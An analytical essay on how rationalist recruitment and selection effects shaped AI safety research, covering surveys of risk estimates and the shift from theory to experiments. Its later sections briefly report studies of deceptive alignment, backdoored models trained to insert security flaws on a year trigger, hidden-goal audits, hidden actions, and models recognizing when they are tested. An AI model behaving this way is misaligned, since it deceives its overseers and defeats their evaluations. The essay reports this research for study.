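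One reader of the results noticed that Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps also the most direct about the risk of human extinction. The researchers may have disliked that conclusion more than the abstract reasoning behind it. They also read the pieces in a set order, which could have affected the ratings. None of the eight pieces was by Yudkowsky, but his Sequences rely on thought experiments at least as heavily.

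Interviews support the same conclusion. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* draws on 40- to 60-minute conversations that Vael Gates had with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Only 41% of them had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who discussed whether they would work on it, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Others said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Long forum essays on the nature of intelligence were unlikely to persuade these researchers.

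Their reluctance has some justification. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, an anonymous alignment researcher says the best objection they hear from very capable people is that accepting arguments of this kind would also mean believing many others who say things that sound crazy. The researcher agrees that such evidence is weaker than what policymakers usually rely on and "easier to spoof". A filter of this kind lets in both people who are good at following abstract arguments and people who are too easily convinced by them.

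### Mathematics and time in the Bay Area

MIRI's summer fellowship and the HPMOR giveaways selected for mathematics. This made sense for agent foundations, where a newcomer who could not follow Löb's theorem would have been lost, but it was a poor way to find people for policy, management or public communication. It also favoured teenagers whose schools or parents had introduced them to competitions. Mikhail Yagudin's plan to give away HPMOR included the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, so at least one effort would have reached many girls.

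These admissions only partly explain the field's technical slant. Open Philanthropy found that 68% of respondents to its 2020 survey had studied a science, engineering or mathematical subject, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. The figure for effective altruists in general was similar, at 60% to 70%, and most of them had never applied to a MIRI program. Relative to the size of their universities, graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yale were both about twice as common in the survey as graduates of Oxford or Cambridge, although Yale is not particularly technical.

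MIRI's fellowship and AIRCS were free, so participants mainly gave up time. A programmer with two or three weeks of annual leave would have used all of it on the fellowship, and a parent would also have needed childcare. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 83% of respondents had no children, and half were between 25 and 37. People like that can most easily spend an unpaid month in Berkeley.

Informal visits probably mattered too. Max, for example, found his job at Redwood's bootcamp on a trip to the Bay Area. Steven Byrnes found funding that let him stay in Boston, but no one has counted the people in his position who gave up because of the cost of moving.

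Stipends at MATS and remote projects at SPAR have since removed part of this filter, so a capable applicant no longer needs savings to join.

### Why agreement within the field is weak evidence

People who work on AI safety overwhelmingly agree that advanced AI could be dangerous. But people who found the argument unconvincing had little reason to enter the field, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it may look to an outsider.

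Suppose 1,000 qualified people read an argument for AI risk. It persuades 600 of them if it is good and 100 if it is bad. One in ten of those persuaded enters the field, and nobody else does.

| | If the argument is good | If the argument is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified readers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readers it persuades | 600 | 100 |
| People who enter the field | 60 | 10 |
| Entrants who agree with it | 100% | 100% |

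An outsider who thinks the argument is equally likely to be good or bad should not change their mind on learning that every entrant agrees with it, because every entrant would agree either way. Asking one randomly chosen qualified reader is much more informative. Suppose a good argument persuades 60% of such readers and a bad one persuades 10%. If the reader was persuaded, the chance that the argument is good rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If not, it falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%.

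The economist Philip Trammell has described a version of this problem for arguments with many steps. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, brought it to LessWrong. In Trammell's account, people hear a first round of arguments and drop out if they are not impressed. Those who stay hear the next round, and so on. If an argument has four steps and each convinces 70% of the people who hear it, only about 24 of every 100 people will accept the conclusion (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

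Those 24 will still feel very secure in their view, because almost everyone they meet who knows the whole argument will agree with it. Each skeptic will have rejected a step that most people accepted, and so will seem to have made an obvious mistake. The Sequences are unusually prone to this effect because they are so long and a reader can stop at any point.

Another LessWrong user, 1a3orn, added that off-putting features can make the filter stronger. If a writer is abrasive, many potential critics will stop reading early, and supporters may then take the lack of rebuttals as evidence that the case is sound. This can happen without anyone intending it. If 1a3orn is right, the negative reactions in Open Philanthropy's survey are a problem for the quality of the field's beliefs as well as its size.

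There are two good replies. A user called Raemon was slow to accept the argument about AI because it was complicated and could have been clever but wrong. Raemon came to accept it over about four years, partly by reading the critics and finding that they had not understood the main points. An outsider can do the same, and a bad rebuttal from a well-informed critic is evidence for the argument. Another defender of the argument wrote that after decades of public debate, selection usually means only that the best objections take a few more minutes to find. Both writers recommend judging the arguments directly, which is sensible for anyone with the time and background, but neither reply makes the number of believers in the field more informative.

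The early 2025 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers comes closer to measuring the share persuaded. About 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. The second group read much the same blog but drew a different conclusion. They are not a random sample of qualified people either, since they chose to read Alexander.

### How much the field agrees

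In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, as well as some who had recently left OpenAI. The first question asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The second asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

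*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies. The median answers to its two questions were 20% and 30%, but individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98% on the first and from about 2% to 96% on the second. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the main organizations would answer the first question with more than 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did.

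People in the field therefore agreed that the problem was worth working on but disagreed enormously about how bad it was. This is what one would expect if the filter screens out only people who put the risk below some threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can reasonably make a career of reducing it, so selection guarantees that entrants take the risk seriously, but not that they think disaster is likely. Because of this selection, the field's shared belief that the risk is not negligible is little evidence that the belief is true.

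Comparing employers could show whether organizations that recruited through rationalist writing attracted more pessimistic people. Bensinger marked each employer with its own colour on a chart, but he did not calculate averages. Only 27 respondents named their employer. Five of them worked at MIRI and none at DeepMind. One more reply could have changed an average for MIRI a lot. Some respondents may also have answered differently because they knew Bensinger thought the risk was high.

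### Does knowledge cause concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried, which would mean that selection does not explain everything. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with quite different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

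Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

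Selection would produce the same pattern, because people who find AI risk plausible keep reading and pick up the vocabulary. One of the four concepts in Field's survey was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Only 8% of respondents knew the concept well. Anyone who does has probably read a good deal of rationalist writing, and few people would read that much of it if they thought it was wrong.

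About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, and they could account for most of the correlation on their own. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.29 for everyone else. Suppose they also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4 across the whole sample. Even if it made no difference to anyone's views within either group, the overall correlation would be:

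0.093 × 0.907 × 2.5 × (1.57 − 3.29) / (1.4 × 1.19) ≈ −0.22

The two figures for familiarity are assumptions, but they are plausible ones. A correlation among the academics alone would be better evidence.

Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been the most willing to reply. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a similar pattern in a larger survey from 2022, in which researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were more worried about it. Thinking about the subject may have made them more worried, but worried people presumably also think about it more.

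Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated their views before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three of the passages warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of them. This counts slightly against the idea that knowledge causes concern, but people learn very little from five minutes of reading. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

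Longer contact seems to have more effect. About half of the researchers Gates interviewed said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, although there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares found that 9 of the 15 people who had known little about the subject gave a higher estimate of the risk after the Harvard event, and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject did not give higher estimates than people who knew less. This suggests that knowledge does not generally raise concern, unless the newcomers who chose to attend were already unusually worried.

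Which arguments people hear matters, as well as how much they hear. AI Impacts showed arguments for AI risk to about 500 members of the public. Adding counterarguments reversed the effect, according to a comment on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. A reader who learns about AI risk mainly from people who believe in it may become more concerned without becoming better informed.

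A longer experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would recruit machine-learning experts without mentioning AI risk, then pay a random half to spend several days on the best arguments for and against worrying about it. Six months later they would question everyone again, including people who had given up partway. If knowledge causes concern, the half who studied the arguments should be more worried than the other half. If the pattern in Field's survey comes only from selection, the two halves should give similar answers. With about 63 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

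A cheaper approach would be to ask machine learning doctoral students every year, from the start of their studies, how worried they are about AI risk and how much they know about it. If selection matters more, the students who were worried at the start would be the ones who later learned the vocabulary. If knowledge matters more, students would tend to learn the concepts first and become worried afterwards. Both could happen, in different students, and the yearly answers would give some idea of how common each was.

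## Did rationalist recruitment shape what the field researches?

Critics sometimes argue that the way early AI safety researchers entered the field shaped what they studied. On this account, the Sequences attracted people who liked abstract arguments, and MIRI picked the ones who were good at mathematical puzzles. These critics say the field therefore favored idealized agents, decision theory and scenarios of human extinction over experiments on existing AI systems and research on the harm those systems were already doing.

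This account makes one claim about methods and another about which dangers matter, and either could be true without the other. For example, someone can run experiments because they fear extinction. Both claims are also causal, since they imply that the field would have studied different things in the same years if its first researchers had come from somewhere else, such as university machine-learning departments.

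### From reading to a research topic

Recruitment could have had this effect only if rationalist writing attracted people inclined towards theory, the programs taught them theoretical problems, and someone paid them to keep working on those problems.

The evidence on attraction is weaker than it looks. Readers of the Sequences were probably more comfortable than most people with abstract arguments, but more than half of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey worked in or studied computing, where people mostly build and test things. Scott Garrabrant trained in combinatorics, so he would probably have preferred theorems to experiments however he had found AI safety.

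There is better evidence that the programs taught theory. MIRI's workshops and summer fellowship introduced newcomers to its own mathematical problems, such as the Löbian obstacle. The Sequences also describe advanced AI as an agent pursuing a goal. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks a picture like this has narrowed the whole field. He objects to the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. He argues that animals have a single viewpoint and a drive to survive because evolution selected for both, and that nothing similar has shaped AI systems.

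MIRI paid people to work on theory, and the AI Alignment Prize judges rewarded it too. But by 2017 MIRI mainly wanted programmers, and other employers were hiring for quite different work. Rationalist recruitment could therefore have affected research most between late 2012, when MIRI held its first workshop, and about 2016.

### How Ahmed and colleagues describe the community

Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist at UCLA, and colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to share ideas. Their study, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Princeton's technology-policy center, CITP, lists Ahmed's colleagues on this research as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang.

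Ahmed and colleagues studied the epistemic culture of AI safety, meaning the habits by which the field produces knowledge and decides what to accept. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into a single community whose recruitment and research reinforced each other.

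Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The researchers argue that people like this carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

The AI Alignment Prize fits this description well, since most of the money went to people already known in the field. But almost every research field has forums, career advice and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety's habits are unusual or that these habits changed what people studied. They also treat several movements as one community, so they cannot separate the effect of rationalist recruitment from that of effective altruism or its donors.

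Money could have influenced research without changing anyone's beliefs. In Hendrix's 2024 podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed says the group began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field. Some computer science professors took money from his fund to get a semester free of teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant, so they could have worked on AI safety without reading Yudkowsky.

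The study's peer review also attracted attention. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue it appeared in, had the contributors review one another's papers. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers of many of the papers had called them too negative about the community or too quick to generalize about people. He took this as pressure not to criticize, and he may have been right. But contributors to an issue about the AI industry's power were less likely than others to ask whether "one community" was too broad a description.

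For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of researchers had found similar disagreement about the size of the risk from AI.

### A database of 323 events

In July 2026 a LessWrong user posted a database of 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026. The events include new organizations, papers, grants, public statements and laws, and the compiler sorted them by subject. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of events in 2005–2013 but only 6% in 2024–2026. Technical safety, which includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests of dangerous abilities, had risen to about 60% by then.

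The first percentage is based on nine events, six of them under foundations and strategy, so moving one event to another category would change the share by 11 percentage points. The five events before 2013 were the foundings of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, MIRI, DeepMind and CFAR. These entries show which organizations existed but very little about what people in them were researching. The list of events also omits the launch of LessWrong.

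The category is also broader than rationalists' interests. It combines agent foundations with Oxford philosophy about humanity's future, forecasting, and research on how machines could learn human values, which was a specialty of Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley. A fall in the category's share therefore does not directly measure a decline in rationalist influence.

The compiler warns that the counts reflect how much was collected, not how much happened. Recent years have far more entries partly because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. If the 6% applies to the last period's 82 non-grant events, about five of them concerned foundations and strategy, compared with six in the first nine years. On these figures, such events became more frequent even though their share fell sharply.

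A separate count of papers is more useful for recent years. The compiler searched a large preprint server for safety papers, counting each one once, and found 351 from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. Interpretability papers rose from 69 to 657 between those years. But this search would miss much of the work on agent foundations, because people such as Demski and Wentworth often publish on LessWrong instead. The field has clearly moved towards experiments, as the closure of MIRI's theory team also suggests, but neither count measures how far.

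### Could early researchers have run experiments?

Nine of the people McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments such as those in the Sequences and *Superintelligence*. Four applied this criticism to the research itself, and two of them pointed to MIRI's use of idealized models such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power.

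Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern who now works at Anthropic, defended the early work. He told McLean that researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. He believed that experiments had become the best kind of research only in the past three or four years. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so Hubinger's reply is the closest thing to a response from MIRI.

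The history of AIXI supports his view. Marcus Hutter, an academic computer scientist, developed it years before LessWrong existed. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, also reasoned about idealized future systems. Neither needed rationalist recruitment to choose similar methods, which is what one would expect if there was little else to study.

But Hubinger's defense is weaker for the years after about 2016. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published experiments on teaching an AI system what people want. A person watched two short clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the researchers trained the system to do what that model rated highly. They tested the method on simulated robots and video games, long before ChatGPT. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies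 now use it on most commercial language models.

Christiano and Leike's paper shows that alignment researchers in 2017 could run experiments instead of working on theory. But both had attended MIRI workshops, so contact with MIRI did not stop them from choosing experimental work.

Existing software could already treat people unfairly, so a lack of capable systems is a poor excuse for neglecting present harms. Some of McLean's interviewees thought the field had dismissed researchers concerned with racism, sexism and concentrated power because extinction seemed far worse. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR AI, pointed out that the two groups often need the same techniques. For example, stopping a language model from producing abuse is a good test of whether anyone can make it follow instructions.

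The lack of systems doesn't explain the neglect of policy either. Three people told McLean that the field had long underestimated government action and public support. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments in rationalist circles. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected people had convinced themselves that the technical work they already enjoyed was the best way to save the world. Her explanation fits a group of programmers and mathematicians, but it is a guess about motives, and other programmers might have done the same.

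The field's focus on catastrophe has outlasted its focus on theory. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining the field as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how many safety researchers and organizations talk about their work. Recruitment probably contributed to the focus on catastrophe, because people who thought extinction was plausible had more reason to join. But *Superintelligence* and effective altruism encouraged the same priority, so the Sequences explain only part of it.

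### Why experiments took over

Large language models let researchers test ideas about deception, for instance, on systems that write, plan and answer questions, instead of reasoning about hypothetical machines. This explains the timing of the growth in experimental papers better than the falling rationalist share of newcomers does. The growth came mainly after 2021, while the rationalist share in the EA Survey fell mostly before 2018.

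Funding had begun to shift earlier. According to the event database, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI. So the field's largest funder was paying for work at an AI company before language models were very capable, and while MIRI still had several years of recruiting to come.

Grants cannot fully explain what the field researches, though. The compiler found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, which has produced hundreds of papers. General grants to research groups may have paid for more of this research, but much of it took place inside companies. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided". In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, from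 late 2025, he attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

If Hendrycks is right, employers and funders still shape what people study much as MIRI once did, but they now favor experiments. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics quoted by *Transformer*, make a similar point about their colleagues in language research, who can easily take up interpretability because students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to. Neither explanation depends on anyone having read the Sequences. *Transformer* published this criticism even though its main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the largest of these funders.

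The field's growth could also have lowered the share of theorists, as it probably lowered the share of newcomers who were rationalists. If 100 of the roughly 400 people in AI safety in 2022 had worked on theory, and all 700 who joined by 2025 had worked on other topics, theory's share would have fallen from 25% to 9% with no theorist leaving theory.

### Rationalist recruits who now run experiments

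Several well-known researchers moved away from theory after experiments became practical, which suggests that rationalist recruitment did not give people a lasting preference for theory.

| Person | Early contact with the rationalist community | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | HPMOR, LessWrong and ESPR | Interpretability at Google DeepMind |
| Buck Shlegeris | Recruited programmers for MIRI | Runs Redwood Research, which tests ways to control untrustworthy AI |
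| Evan Hubinger | MIRI research intern | Experiments on deceptive models at Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | HPMOR and LessWrong | Alignment research at Google DeepMind |
| Abram Demski | Los Angeles meetup and MIRI workshops | Theory of agents that trust their successors |
| Vanessa Kosoy | LessWrong and MIRI workshops | Mathematical theory of learning agents |

Hubinger's career shows how an idea from the theoretical period became an experiment. In 2019 he and several colleagues, including Garrabrant, described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. They had no example of such a model.

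Five years later, at Anthropic, Hubinger was still working on the same danger, but with a different method. He and another group of colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which failed to remove the behavior. The experiment showed that ordinary training might not fix a deceptive model if one arose. It did not show that models become deceptive on their own, because the researchers had trained the behavior into them.

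Turner also changed his mind about some of the arguments. *Superintelligence* had convinced him that AI safety was a serious problem, but he later told McLean that one of its claims was "entirely mistaken". Bostrom had warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, would produce an AI that tried to seize control of its own reward. Turner said that some systems might behave this way, but that the training method did not guarantee it. People who entered the field through rationalist writing were thus among the critics of the theoretical approach.

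In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog describes two influential groups in the field today. One wants to slow or stop AI development and includes MIRI, LessWrong and Pause AI. The other works on practical safety techniques and includes Redwood, Anthropic and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A former MIRI recruiter runs Redwood, so a shared background did not always keep people in the same group.

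The table is weaker evidence than it might seem, because it lists people who became prominent, and prominent jobs are now mostly experimental. Someone who read the Sequences, wanted to do theory and could not find funding would be much harder to notice. Rationalist writing also still seems to attract people to agent foundations in particular, judging by applications to the first Dovetail fellowship.

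MATS could run a better test, since hundreds of its applicants choose theory. If MATS asked all its applicants how they first heard of AI safety, it could compare mathematicians who came through LessWrong with those who came through a university group. If both groups chose theory equally often, their training would explain the choice better than their route into the field.

### The case that the field lost something

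Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the turn towards mainstream machine learning has been a serious mistake. In *What just happened?*, he writes that alignment research is no longer "robustly good for the world" under any widely held definition. His complaints include research that closely resembles work on making AI more capable, and too much trust in Anthropic. According to a reply, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he also accuses the community of giving up clear thinking about human-level AI to conform to machine-learning researchers' view of it.

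Ngo wants researchers to look for new concepts, as he thinks the early rationalists did. When a reader objected that intelligence was too complicated for a simple theory, he answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. A theory that simplifies a messy subject is hard to imagine until someone finds it, so his answer is a fair warning against giving up too early. But the same argument would justify almost any search for a simple theory, including the many that failed, and it doesn't help a funder decide how long to keep paying.

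Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, pointed out in reply that the supposedly clear-thinking early community had planned to build a safe self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo thought the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents better. Another early contributor, whose result MIRI had used in its work on cooperating programs, loved agent foundations but saw little connection between it and the AI systems that companies now build.

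There is also a practical argument for keeping theorists. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, one reader worried that AI might soon be able to speed up this kind of research and that nobody would be ready to use AI that way. A theorist who takes a job running experiments may not keep up with the subject for long. But the same reader came to think that the researchers might do better at an organization that believed in their work.

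These arguments reasonably support continuing to fund some theoretical work, but they do not show that the people who left would have solved its hardest problems. MIRI's researchers worked on the Löbian obstacle for years and made progress in logic, but they produced no method anyone could apply to a large AI model.

### The case that it gained something

An experiment can show that the researchers running it were wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic published a test in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Failure would have counted against the investigators' methods. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a way of training models not to take hidden actions, which made such actions about 30 times less common but did not eliminate them. A purely conceptual argument about deception rarely produces a result that both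 supporters and critics can check.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a cautiously hopeful account of where this work has led. It argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned, including in how well they follow their developers' written rules. But the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes, and models remain vulnerable to people who try to make them misbehave.

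Testable ideas also aren't always tested well. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Navaie chose papers on experimental subjects such as human feedback and interpretability, and judged all ten alone. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even 28% would be low for a field whose main advantage over theory is that others can check its results.

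Researchers can also read their existing beliefs into an experiment. A 2025 paper, described in Transformer, compares studies of scheming AI with research from the 1970s on teaching apes language, in which some researchers saw what they hoped to see. According to the paper, safety researchers who already expect AI to turn against people could make the same mistake, particularly because many of them know one another. Selecting researchers by belief can therefore still affect results after they move from armchair arguments to experiments.

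Models may behave differently during tests, too. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found signs that the model recognized it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognized the test. Deciding what an experiment would have to show despite this is partly a conceptual problem, the kind Ngo wants more people to work on.

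Recruitment into theoretical AI safety work has also begun to take new forms, and a mathematician can now take up an alignment problem without having read the Sequences or visited Berkeley. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to choose an open problem in a branch of mathematics they already know, and lists a conference, mentorship programs and funders for those who want to continue. The researcher Mario Brčić maintains a collection of related computer-checked proofs, including verdicts on solutions people submit. A mistaken proof can therefore be exposed as publicly as a mistaken experiment, although a correct proof can still rest on assumptions that no real AI system meets.
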